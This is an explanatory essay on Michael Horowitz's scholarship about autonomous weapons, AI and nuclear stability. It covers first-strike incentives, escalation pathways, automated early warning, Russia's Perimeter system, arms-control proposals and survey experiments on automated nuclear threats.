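# Michael Horowitz on autonomous weapons, speed, deterrence and nuclear stability

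## The two papers and the ideas they rest on

Michael Horowitz is an American political scientist who studies how militaries adopt new technology and how that changes the risk of war. In 2019 he published two papers on whether autonomous weapons and artificial intelligence (AI) make war, and nuclear war in particular, more likely. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In both papers, the answer depends on where a military uses autonomy, how people work with the machines, and how secure a state already feels. Software that spots a missile launch sooner could give a president more time to think, but it could also help start a war if no officer checks its alarms. A government that fears losing its nuclear forces in a surprise attack has more reason to accept that risk.

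Horowitz is the Richard Perry Professor at the University of Pennsylvania. From 2022 to 2024 he served in the Pentagon as deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities. He also directed its Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, and his office rewrote the American policy on autonomous weapons. Back at the university, he returned to nuclear stability in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026), published in the spring issue of the *Texas National Security Review*.

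The first of the 2019 papers, *When Speed Kills*, appeared in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* and covers both conventional and nuclear deterrence. Horowitz looks at two properties of lethal autonomous weapon systems, the term he uses in this paper: they may operate faster than weapons under human direction, and they may reduce human control over battlefield choices. He asks how these properties affect arms races, deterrence, the temptation to strike first in a crisis, and escalation once a war is under way. He draws on classic research in security studies and on examples from military history. GovAI's abstract of a talk on the same argument, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, also describes this method.

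Horowitz wrote *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, a preprint from December 2019, with Paul Scharre, who had written the book *Army of None* on autonomous weapons, and the defence analyst Alexander Velez-Green. The paper covers nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack, decide on nuclear use and transmit orders. It also covers uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons, such as bombers and submarines, and conventional autonomous weapons whose use could unsettle the nuclear balance. The three writers see benefits as well as risks, and expect careful automation to make some nuclear operations more reliable and to provide more time in a crisis. When Horowitz summarised the argument for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, he saw "some risk" in automating early warning but a potentially "large risk" in conventional uses, according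 to NTI's *Risky Business*.

Both papers are theoretical, since nobody has data on how AI performs in a nuclear crisis. They draw on deterrence theory, psychological research on how people use automated aids, and historical cases. Even in 2026, Horowitz writes that scholars lack the evidence for an empirical assessment because militaries have barely begun to bring AI into the nuclear domain. A historical case, such as a failed alarm or a general's refusal of a better rifle, can show that a mechanism is possible but not how often it would operate with different machines and governments. The papers therefore make conditional claims about what becomes more likely when a state has certain fears or equipment.

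### Deterrence by retaliation

Nuclear deterrence works by threatening retaliation, so that a state refrains from attacking because it expects unacceptable damage in return. A large arsenal alone does not make this threat credible, because an opponent might be able to destroy it in a surprise attack. A state needs a second-strike capability, which is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. Thomas Schelling, an American economist and perhaps the best-known strategic theorist of the Cold War, argued that the balance between two rivals is stable only when neither side can use a first strike to destroy the other's ability to retaliate.

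A small calculation shows why it matters whether a rival's missiles would survive a first strike. Suppose a government in a crisis thinks its rival will attack with probability *p*. If the government waits, it loses *S* if the rival attacks and nothing otherwise. If it strikes first, it loses *F*, the damage from whatever the rival has left. Striking first looks better when *F* < *pS*, or when *p* is greater than *F*/*S*. As an invented example, suppose *S* is 100. If a first strike would destroy most of the rival's missiles, *F* might be 20, and striking first would look better if the government thought an attack was more than 20 percent likely. If the rival keeps missiles on submarines that nobody can find, *F* might be 95, and the government would have to think an attack was more than 95 percent likely.

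The problem gets worse when both forces are vulnerable, because each government knows that the other is making the same calculation. A's fear gives B a reason to fear A, which raises *p* on both sides, though neither wanted a war at the start. Hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers break this cycle, but a technology that finds them can restore it. A counterforce strike is an attack meant to destroy the opponent's nuclear forces before they can be used, and the belief that one might succeed is enough to lower *F*. The central question of the nuclear paper is whether states in that position turn to automation.

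### What "stability" covers

Strategic stability here mainly means that no side feels pressure to start or escalate a war it does not want. It has three parts in the special issue that contained *When Speed Kills*. Peacetime stability means that no side has an incentive to race for arms, crisis stability means that no side has an incentive to strike first when tension is high, and wartime stability means that no side has an incentive to escalate a war that has begun.

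A technology can affect these parts differently. In *When Speed Kills*, Horowitz bases his argument about arms races on uncertainty. States do not know how well autonomous weapons will perform or how far their rivals have got, since much of the research also has civilian uses. If fear of a rival's progress outweighs officers' unease about fielding unproven weapons, a race could follow. The uncertainty also makes it hard to write binding treaty limits, because nobody fully understands the technology yet. In the political scientist Ryan Grauer's reading, Horowitz thinks a disruption of peacetime stability is unlikely in the short term and is less sure about the long term. Horowitz's argument about crises concerns speed instead.

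Grauer (2020), assessing the special issue in *Article Review 137*, mainly complains that authors do not agree on what strategic stability consists of. One contributor, writing on hypersonic missiles, defines it as arms-race stability plus crisis stability, with no mention of escalation during a war. Another, writing on 3D printing, does much the same, and the two who model cyber weapons seem to offer no definition. If well-made treaties stopped hypersonic missiles from causing arms races or first strikes, but the missiles still pushed a war towards escalation, it would be unclear whether strategic stability had gone down. Grauer asks whether all three parts are necessary or whether one or two would do, and finds no answer in the issue.

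Horowitz's later work does not fully settle this. In 2026 he calls a situation stable when two or more countries perceive a stable balance of power and see no need to start or escalate a war unless they do so deliberately. This definition covers crises and wartime, but it includes arms races only through their effect on the balance. The introduction to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the roundtable in which his article appeared, defines stability more narrowly, as a situation in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use. If an autonomous patrol boat drew two states into an unwanted naval battle with no nuclear weapons involved, that would count against stability under Horowitz's definition but might not under the introduction's. The claim that AI "undermines strategic stability" can therefore mean different things,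 depending on which kind of pressure its author has in mind.

### How a war escalates without anyone choosing it

War can still happen under stability in this sense, but only if someone intends it. The 2019 papers mostly examine the danger of unintended war, which can come about in several ways.

Accidental escalation is an escalatory act that a state did not intend, caused by malfunction, human error or loss of control. One nearly happened in October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis. According to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which takes the story from the political scientist Scott Sagan, a bear at the perimeter of a military base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off alerts across the region. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm for the start of a war sounded by mistake. An officer caught the error before nuclear-armed interceptors took off.

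Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state acts deliberately and its systems work properly, but it unknowingly crosses an opponent's red line. For example, many satellites and communications networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A state might attack such a network to blind the enemy's conventional army, and the enemy might interpret this as the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. Better engineering could have prevented the alarm at Volk Field, but it would not help here because the weapon hit its intended target.

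Catalytic escalation occurs when a third party provokes two states to escalate against each other. A third government, or a group of hackers, might feed false signals into one state's early-warning system to make that state believe its rival has launched missiles. Horowitz lists spoofing by third parties among the weaknesses of AI-based early warning, though he cites no case of it.

### Rules, learning and weapons

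The terms "AI" and "autonomy" are poor guides to what a machine does. In rule-based automation, engineers write instructions such as "if the radar shows an object with this speed and heading, sound the alarm." The instructions can be very complicated, but people chose them and can read them. In machine learning, engineers give a program many examples, and it derives patterns from them that nobody wrote down. Rule-based systems fail in situations the engineers didn't foresee, while learned systems can fail less predictably when they receive inputs unlike their training data. This is a serious problem for nuclear early warning because there is no large collection of real nuclear attacks to learn from, so developers have to train on simulations.

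An autonomous weapon can use either technique. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the American definition depends on the human's role in targeting, not on the technology in the system. The Phalanx, an automatic gun that has protected warships from missiles since 1980, therefore qualifies in its automatic mode, although its software is old. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) finds that the predominant definition covers such ship defences as well as the futuristic systems people usually picture. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) treats weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions as a narrower category with its own risks, including poor reliability in unfamiliar environments.

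In a March 2026 interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz says that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, often with deterministic software. A developer can now train an image classifier on, say, pictures of Russian tanks and put it aboard a drone that searches an area for them. Some Ukrainian drones can finish the last kilometre of an attack this way after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Horowitz does not think large language models are ready for use in autonomous weapons.

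When the 2019 nuclear paper discusses automation in nuclear forces, it mostly means the older, rule-based kind. Horowitz and his co-authors judged the machine learning of the day too immature for nuclear tasks, but the technology has advanced a long way since. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls the spread of modern machine learning into a wider set of military operations "a categorically new phase". Horowitz now writes mainly about machine learning. Some of the 2019 argument still applies, because a state that fears a disarming strike has the same reason to automate its response whichever technique its engineers use. But readers have to check the paper's claims about reliability again for each system.

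### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomy usually describe human control in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can stop it.

The Phalanx, for example, can move between these arrangements. Normally an operator controls it directly. When more missiles come in than a person can track, the operator can switch it to automatic, and it engages them faster than a human could. The operator is then at best on the loop, and has little chance to intervene if the engagement is over in seconds.

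Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that it may be time to drop this vocabulary for conventional weapons. He thinks talk of a loop suggests continuous supervision that ordinary weapons never had. The American policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels" of human judgment over the use of force, and he says its drafters deliberately left out the words "human in the loop". His example is a future air-to-air missile that finds its target by computer vision where communications have failed. Nobody can overrule it after launch, but a commander has authorised the use of force and an operator has fired the missile, much as with the radar-guided missiles that air forces already use.

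Horowitz is defending a policy that his own office wrote, and his argument has a gap. A commander who authorises a mission against enemy bombers makes a different decision from a person who looks at one aircraft and approves the shot. "Human judgment" covers both decisions, while the older terms, though clumsy, distinguish them. The distinction is important to the question in the 2019 papers because a single shot can start an unwanted escalation.

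Horowitz makes an exception for nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a person in the loop for actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. He finds the phrasing awkward but defensible, given how destructive the weapons are. Because it includes the word "informing", the commitment covers the warnings that reach the president beforehand as well as the launch order. The commitment doesn't specify how closely the person has to examine what the machine reports.

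## How speed and delegation affect a crisis

*When Speed Kills* argues that, in a crisis, the speed of autonomous weapons gives a state a reason to attack first, while doubts about its own weapons and about the enemy's programming give it a reason to hold back.

### Giving up control for speed

A remotely piloted drone has to send pictures to its operator and wait for a command, so a drone that decides for itself can react faster. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, see this speed as a clear tactical advantage over a remote-controlled enemy. A weapon with no radio link is also harder to jam or hijack. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, give the example of an aircraft that avoids air defences or wins a dogfight because it reacts sooner. They conjecture that many such gains could speed up a whole campaign.

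Competition can push a government to delegate more to machines than it would like. In 2016 Robert Work, then the American deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would hand lethal decisions to machines only where events move faster than human reactions, as in cyber or electronic warfare. Altmann and Sauer report that he conceded a rival with fewer scruples might force it to reconsider. Horowitz and colleagues add that fast automated reactions may strengthen deterrence when only one side has them but do harm when both do.

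Losing human control matters because people can use a delay to reconsider. A captain who sees a hostile patrol boat turn away can hold fire or call headquarters, even if the rules allow a shot. An autonomous boat applies rules that engineers wrote, or patterns it learned, before the crisis began, and it can cause trouble even when it works as designed. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) warned that even robust and secure military AI could make relations between states less stable by speeding up combat.

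An opponent also has trouble finding out what the boat will do. Two boats with the same hull and gun may run different software, so one asks permission before returning fire and the other does not. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, contrasts such software with ships, tanks and aircraft, which a rival can count and compare. Its author expects that opposing military AI systems will probably first meet in combat, because no state will reveal beforehand what its systems can do.

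### Fear of a rival against doubts about the weapon

Horowitz's condition for an arms race is that fear of a rival outweighs officers' unease about unproven weapons. This doesn't settle whose view would prevail inside a government. Grauer says research is still needed on the political settings in which soldiers' doubts about a new system would prevail over civilians' worries about the enemy.

The AI Frontiers commentary gives a reason to expect fear of falling behind to outweigh caution. Between 1908 and 1912 Germany launched 17 capital ships to Britain's 29, yet its smaller fleet remained a threat throughout the First World War. Today's leaders, by contrast, seem to treat second place in AI as a total loss. A leader who believes that will have little patience with an admiral who wants two more years of testing. Still, speeches about winning the AI race are weak evidence of what a navy will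 deploy.

A race might also change how much an attacker can gain. In the same special issue as Horowitz's article, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe model cyber weapons and find that growing investment favours attackers at first and defenders later. Grauer says drone swarms could follow the same pattern. If they do, a crisis early in a swarm race would be more dangerous than the same crisis ten years later.

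### The decision to strike first

In Grauer's summary, Horowitz argues that the speed of autonomous weapons could encourage a first strike, but that governments could be less eager to launch one if they doubt their own weapons will work or don't know how the enemy has programmed its weapons to respond.

According to the rule from the previous section, striking first looks better when *p* is greater than *F*/*S*. This rule shows how these pressures combine. The numbers below are invented and don't come from either of the 2019 papers.

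| Situation | Cost of striking first (*F*) | Cost of being struck first (*S*) | Strike if the chance of attack (*p*) is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower weapons on both sides | 40 | 60 | 0.67 |
| Fast autonomous weapons | 40 | 100 | 0.40 |
| Fast autonomous weapons that the government doubts | 55 | 100 | 0.55 |

Speed raises *S* because a state that waits may lose much of its force before it can react. Doubt raises *F* because a strike might fail, or might set off an automatic response larger than any human commander would have ordered. A government that puts the chance of being attacked at 50 percent would wait in the first case, strike in the second and wait in the third. Doubt would have to raise *F* to about 67 to cancel the effect of speed completely.

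Doubt can also encourage a government to strike first. If it distrusts its automated defences more than its attack drones, it expects to suffer more if the enemy moves first. If that fear raises *S* to 140 in the third case, the threshold falls to 0.39, slightly below its level without doubt. Any restraint that doubt does produce may be temporary, because tests and combat experience will reduce a government's doubts about its own weapons while the advantage of speed remains. Experience may reveal less about the enemy's programming, which a software update can change overnight.

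### From a fast conventional war to nuclear use

In the 2019 nuclear paper, the path to nuclear use begins with a conventional war in which a nuclear-armed state fights an opponent whose autonomous forces move faster than the state's commanders can follow. The state's leaders fear that they will lose before they can make a considered decision. They might even be unable to tell that defeat is coming. They also fear that the opponent could destroy their nuclear forces, or the system that commands them, before they can respond.

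Horowitz and colleagues expect such leaders to look for ways to save time. They might put nuclear forces on higher alert, automate more of the launch process, or pre-delegate, which means giving field commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons. They might also adopt a doctrine of preemption and plan to strike before an expected attack. Horowitz's 2026 article adds launch on warning, in which a state fires when its sensors indicate incoming missiles, before they land.

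These measures all protect a state against losing its weapons before it can use them, but they also make a mistake harder to stop. Under launch on warning, a false alarm can lead to a real launch. Under pre-delegation, a colonel who has lost contact with the capital may have to judge alone whether the government still exists. The opponent may also notice the preparations and mistake them for the start of an attack.

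Drawing on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Horowitz also argues that speed pushes leaders towards quick, intuitive judgment and away from slower, deliberate reasoning. The AI Frontiers commentary gives the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and dropped them later. Its main concern is hypersonic glide weapons, whose guidance relies on AI. By manoeuvring around sensors, they could cut the time for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. These weapons shorten the warning of a single attack, whereas the problem in the 2019 papers is that machine-speed war gives leaders less time to understand a whole campaign.

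A state might also turn to nuclear weapons because it is losing, however long the war takes. In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration relied on nuclear weapons to offset the larger conventional forces of the Soviet bloc. Horowitz and colleagues think autonomous swarms could put a modern state in a similar position. They quote Russian strategists who wrote in 2009 that robotic systems might one day "yield results comparable to the battlefield efficiency of nuclear weapons".

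### Wrong targets and outside interference

Autonomous weapons could lead to nuclear escalation even when leaders do not fear losing. An autonomous weapon might hit part of a regional command network that also connects to the nuclear command system. An autonomous cyber weapon might spread into military networks that its operators did not mean to target. In either case, the victim could conclude that a disarming attack had begun.

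Such a strike is hard to classify as one type of escalation. If the weapon malfunctioned, the escalation was accidental. But the weapon might have worked properly and struck a communications bunker that fitted its target description, without anyone on the attacking side knowing that the bunker carried nuclear orders. That would be closer to inadvertent escalation, because the commander intended to attack bunkers, though not this one.

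A third party could also exploit the weapons. Horowitz and colleagues imagine a limited conventional war between two nuclear powers. An outsider who hopes to gain from a larger war hacks one side's autonomous weapon and sends it against targets that both sides have so far spared. If this happens during heavy fighting, the victim has little time to work out who was responsible. They cite no case of this, and the hacker would need access to a military system at the right moment. The scenario is plausible mainly because people know so little about how these weapons behave that an odd attack would not obviously look like an outsider's work.

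### Reasons to expect less danger

Automation can also give leaders more time. Modern sensors collect more data than analysts can examine, and the Pentagon's first AI project, Project Maven, used software to help them watch drone video. Horowitz and colleagues argue that a clearer picture could reassure leaders that no surprise attack is under way. It could also discourage a rival from trying one, since the rival would expect to be discovered. In a nuclear alert, the gain might be minutes. With invented figures, if a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive and analysts take 8 to confirm the launch, leaders have 17 minutes left. Software that confirms it in 2 minutes gives them 23, if they trust the result.

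Horowitz's second reply to his own earlier argument is now that countries already allow for conventional defeat in their nuclear war plans, since most situations that call for nuclear weapons begin with a serious setback on the battlefield. A rapid defeat would be terrible but not unforeseen, and it need not destroy the ability to retaliate. He thinks shared command systems for nuclear and conventional forces complicate this. Plans are also less useful if they depend on leaders having days to carry them out.

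Cheap autonomy might help weaker states too. Much of the technology comes from commercial firms and spreads more easily than stealth aircraft or jet engines. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a state that can defend itself with inexpensive drones may rely less on nuclear threats. They also warn that swarms could give one side a decisive lead. Which outcome occurs depends on how quickly rivals can copy each other.

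The 2026 war between the United States and Iran offers some evidence against a link between fast weapons and quick wars. According to AI Frontiers, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, and one military analysis called the cycle of finding and hitting targets a "90-second war". Yet that cycle went on for months without producing a sudden national defeat. The war is a poor test of the nuclear part of the argument, however, because Iran had no nuclear arsenal to fall back on.

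### How much of the danger comes from technology

Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, a political scientist, see much greater danger than Horowitz does. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They argue that autonomous weapons are "prone to proliferation and bound to foment an arms race", and that the race will make crises less stable. They compare these weapons to Cold War missiles that carried several independently targeted warheads. Those missiles came out of an arms race and increased both sides' fear of a first strike and the pressure to launch on warning.

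The spread of cheap technology alarms Altmann and Sauer, though it might reassure Horowitz's weaker state. They point out that laser sensors for self-driving cars had fallen in price from five figures to a few hundred dollars. Second- or third-tier states, and perhaps armed groups, could build crude autonomous weapons without meeting a professional army's standards. Their earlier blog post, *Speed kills! Why we need to hit the brakes on “killer robots”*, describes two opposing swarms in a crisis with only seconds to react. Because of a sensor error, one swarm wrongly detects an attack by the other, and its "counter"-attack starts the fighting. Sauer also argued for a ban in the Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*.

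Caitlin Talmadge, one of the editors of the special issue, reaches a different view after studying how new nuclear weapons, precision targeting and the targeting of command systems affected escalation in the Cold War. In Grauer's account of her article, these technologies rarely created a reason to escalate by themselves. Political and military leaders chose to develop them, and they then tended to accelerate pressures that had other causes.

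Talmadge's finding counts against the claim that autonomous weapons are "bound" to have a particular effect. It is a weaker objection to restricting them, because if two governments already have reasons to escalate, a technology that speeds up escalation leaves them less time to stop. Her cases also come from a period when few weapons could fire without a human decision.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an autonomous weapon. Altmann and Sauer class ship defences such as the Phalanx as "automatic" precursors, so they wrote in 2017 that autonomous weapons were not yet operational. Horowitz counts these defences, so by his definition autonomous weapons have been in use for decades without starting a war. But most of that experience is with guns that shoot at incoming missiles, which makes it a weak guide to swarms that search for targets near an enemy's coast.

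History gives some further support to the less alarmed side. Horowitz and colleagues know of no accidental war, and they cite a study by the political scientist Dan Reiter subtitled "Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen". A high threshold for striking first would help explain that record. *When Speed Kills* warns that faster weapons could lower that threshold.

### Agreements about weapons that are hard to inspect

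Arms control treaties usually limit things that inspectors can count. Horowitz argues that states cannot easily write limits for a technology they do not yet understand. His argument applies strongly to autonomy, because a drone's appearance does not reveal how much it decides for itself. Altmann and Sauer add that these weapons need no ores or centrifuges, so governments have few points at which to control supply. They also warn that a fast arms race can overtake negotiations. These problems help explain why they want restrictions early, but also make those restrictions difficult to enforce.

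Horowitz proposes an autonomous incidents agreement modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set up notification procedures and shared information to keep naval encounters from escalating. He thinks the 1972 agreement mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. Under the new one, states would share information about autonomous systems, especially those deployed in the field, and would have an incentive to notify each other when something might go wrong.

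Suppose an autonomous boat fires on a foreign frigate because of a software fault. Its owner wants to say that nobody ordered the attack, but the victim cannot see the fault and has reason to suspect a lie. An established channel would at least let the owner explain quickly, and earlier notices about the boat might make the explanation more believable. Horowitz expects the arrangement to work best in peacetime. He also warns that the shared information might expose a military's capabilities or help a rival make its own weapons more reliable. The agreement could reduce the danger of a misunderstood accident, but both sides would keep their fast weapons, so the incentive to strike first would remain.

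States have also tried to agree on broader rules through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty with 128 parties. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that, before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a Peruvian ambassador proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries had wanted a draft a year earlier. Midway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of binding rules, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

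*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that diplomats at the conference could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. According to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections. On 21 November the parties instead told negotiators "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. States can therefore start drafting rules, but any one of them can still block the text.

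## Why insecure nuclear states may automate

The central hypothesis of Horowitz and his co-authors' 2019 nuclear paper is that the less a state trusts its second-strike capability, the more risk it will accept from automation. The prospect of a fast conventional war can weaken that trust. A state can also lack it in peacetime because it has few weapons or thinks a rival can find them. Horowitz repeats the hypothesis in his 2026 article.

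### Missed attacks and false alarms

An early-warning system can miss a real attack or report one that isn't happening. If engineers make a given system more sensitive, it will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms. Missing the start of a first strike is more dangerous for a state that might lose everything in the first hour than for one whose submarines would survive and could still retaliate. Horowitz and colleagues see this difference in American and Chinese priorities. Americans tend to worry more about false alarms, while Chinese experts, whose country has a much smaller arsenal, have worried more about missing an attack.

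A calculation that is not from the paper shows how much two such states can differ. Suppose sensors report an attack, and *p* is now the probability that the report is true. *C* is the loss from answering a false alarm and so starting a nuclear war by mistake, and *L* is the loss from failing to answer a real attack. The expected loss is (1 − *p*)*C* for a state that launches on the warning and *pL* for a state that waits. Launching looks better when *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

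Suppose two nuclear states both rate the harm of launching on a false alarm (*C*) at 1,000. One has hidden submarines and can retaliate a day later, so it might rate the harm of waiting during a real attack (*L*) at 10. It should launch only if it is more than 99 percent sure that it is under attack. The other state expects to lose its whole arsenal if it waits, so it rates *L* at 1,000 and should launch if it is more than 50 percent sure.

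Better sensors do not necessarily make the insecure state less dangerous. Suppose the chance of an attack at a tense moment is 1 in 1,000, and the sensors catch 99 percent of attacks but also raise a false alarm 1 time in 1,000. When the alarm sounds, there is just under a 50 percent chance that it is real, so both states wait. If new software cuts false alarms to 1 in 10,000, that chance rises to about 91 percent. The secure state still waits, but the insecure state launches, with about a 9 percent chance that it has started a war because of a false alarm.

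An insecure state also has little time to respond to an attack. Software might detect a launch sooner, and a machine could pass on the order to retaliate if the leaders were dead. A state with hidden submarines would gain little from either and would still bear the risk of a malfunction. Horowitz therefore expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than the United States does. He thinks confidence in American retaliatory forces may be one reason senior US officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks.

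Horowitz notes that a larger arsenal or more sophisticated launch vehicles might reduce a state's need for dangerous uses of AI. If so, an arms control treaty that keeps an insecure state's arsenal small could push it towards automation.

### Finding missiles and submarines

Experts disagree about how vulnerable nuclear arsenals are. For most of the nuclear age, states protected their weapons by hiding them or by hardening them, for example in reinforced silos. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that the computer revolution has weakened both methods, because accurate weapons can destroy hardened sites and better remote sensing can find hidden ones.

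AI could make hiding even harder. Horowitz describes drones that watch mobile missile launchers for long periods while software combines their data with other intelligence almost in real time. A navy could place sensors in the passages between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom to detect passing submarines. Task Force Ocean, a programme of the US Office of Naval Research, tried to train software to track better than people.

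Horowitz and his co-authors replied in 2019 that finding a weapon is only the first step towards destroying it. Someone has to send a mobile launcher's position to a missile or aircraft, and the launcher may move before the missile or aircraft arrives. Its crew can also hide it or put out decoys. A small underwater drone carries little power, so its sensors have a short range and it cannot follow a nuclear submarine for long. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so the drone also has difficulty reporting what it finds. Horowitz thinks that even for British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known narrow waters, a navy would need so many sensors that progress in AI alone would not be enough.

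The attacker also has to destroy nearly everything at once. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 95 percent chance of finding and hitting each of 20 launchers. If those chances are independent, it has only a 36 percent chance of destroying all 20. At 99 percent per launcher, the chance rises to 82 percent, but it falls to 37 percent if the defender has 100 launchers. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a broken satellite link could spoil the whole attack and a flaw in the defender's camouflage could expose every launcher.

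The case against Lieber and Press is strongest for the United States. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), an exchange with Lieber and Press, Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object that the pair give no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines are vulnerable. That objection is less reassuring for a country with a few dozen launchers and no submarines at sea, the kind of country Horowitz expects to be tempted to automate.

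A government can never be sure its submarines are safe, even when they are, because a rival that had learned to track them would keep that secret. If the government plans for the worst, it raises *L* in the calculation above.

Horowitz concedes that the risk would grow if AI and related technologies, such as batteries and communications, advanced faster than most experts assume. To illustrate the uncertainty, he cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected machines to do mathematical research in about 45 years. AI systems were already proving major open conjectures in 2026, so that forecast was decades too slow. This weakens any reassurance that depends on slow progress in software, such as the hope that no program could detect a faint submarine in ocean noise. But better algorithms don't remove the physical limits on sending radio signals through seawater or powering a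 small drone for months. Faster progress might also make early-warning software more reliable, so it could either increase or reduce stability overall.

### Nuclear weapons without a crew

A state that fears an attack could destroy its nuclear forces might put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. Without a crew to feed and rest, a submarine could stay at sea for years, and a bomber that refuels in the air could fly for weeks. For a country with few weapons, this could make retaliation more certain, because fewer weapons would be at a base when an attack came. But no one would be on board to notice that an order made no sense or that a navigation system had failed, and a hacker might disable the vehicle or take control of it.

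The United States considered this trade-off and kept the crew for nuclear missions. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who was in charge of its nuclear bombers, said he liked "the man in the loop" for the new B-21. Russian sources have speculated about an uncrewed nuclear bomber, and in 2018 Vladimir Putin described Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle with a very large nuclear warhead. Horowitz considers Poseidon more a torpedo than a platform, and reports controversy over whether it exists and how close it is to deployment. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, August 2026) still listed nuclear-armed underwater drones among the weapons Russia is developing to get around missile defences.

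Horowitz and colleagues calculated in 2019 that the Poseidon torpedo, at 70 knots, would take about 41 hours to travel from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, to New York. That is correct if their distance of 2,900 miles is in nautical miles; in ordinary miles, the trip would take 36 hours. A ballistic missile takes about half an hour. The delay matters little for retaliation, since the target city cannot move, and a weapon that survives a first strike could make Russian leaders less anxious to launch on warning. The delay matters more for control, because two governments might agree to a ceasefire on the first day and then have trouble getting an order to stop through to the torpedo.

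### Perimeter

The Soviet Union partly automated nuclear retaliation. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) describes Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, as a network of radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors. Once someone switched it on, it monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it found them, it checked for a working link to the leadership, and if there was none, it gave launch authority to an official in a protected bunker. In Horowitz's account, it could also fire communication rockets that carried the launch order to missile crews.

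Experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Schwartz and Horowitz think it may still be active in some form. In their account, a person made the final decision, so the system was only partly automatic.

According to accounts that Horowitz and colleagues cite in the 2019 paper, Perimeter was meant to relieve Soviet leaders of pressure to launch early. A leader with an unclear warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. In the earlier calculation, this lowers *L*. If *L* fell from 1,000 to 100, the threshold for launching on warning would rise from 50 to 91 percent. Perimeter also creates a new risk, since a nuclear accident that also cut communications might produce the same sensor readings as an attack that had killed the government.

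Perimeter also shows that a state's security depends on more than the number of weapons it has. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, but it feared that a sudden strike would kill everyone with the authority to use them. In 2019 two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed an automated response system for the United States on similar grounds, arguing that hypersonic and stealthy missiles were leaving too little time to respond. The proposal fits the hypothesis, although it came from two individuals and the government has not adopted it.

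### Automated retaliation as a threat

A state might also automate to frighten an opponent. A nuclear-armed opponent may not believe a threat, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. Schelling compared such a contest to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the car, only the other can swerve to avoid a crash. A machine programmed to launch might make a threat believable in the same way, because it would follow its instructions even if that was suicidal.

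An automated nuclear system can make a threat more credible only if the opponent knows that it exists and is switched on. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues doubted that a state could show this. Horowitz later tested the idea with Joshua Schwartz, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, in survey experiments for *Delegating Destruction*.

The participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version he keeps control of the decision, while in the other Russian AI systems will launch automatically if early-warning sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. The participants then estimated the chance of nuclear use if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft anyway, and said whether they would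 support NATO doing so.

| Sample | Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Did it reduce support for crossing the line? | Did it make an accidental launch seem more likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 British citizens, September 2023 | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | Yes, by over 13 points |
| About 1,060 British citizens, February 2024 | Yes | No significant effect | Yes |
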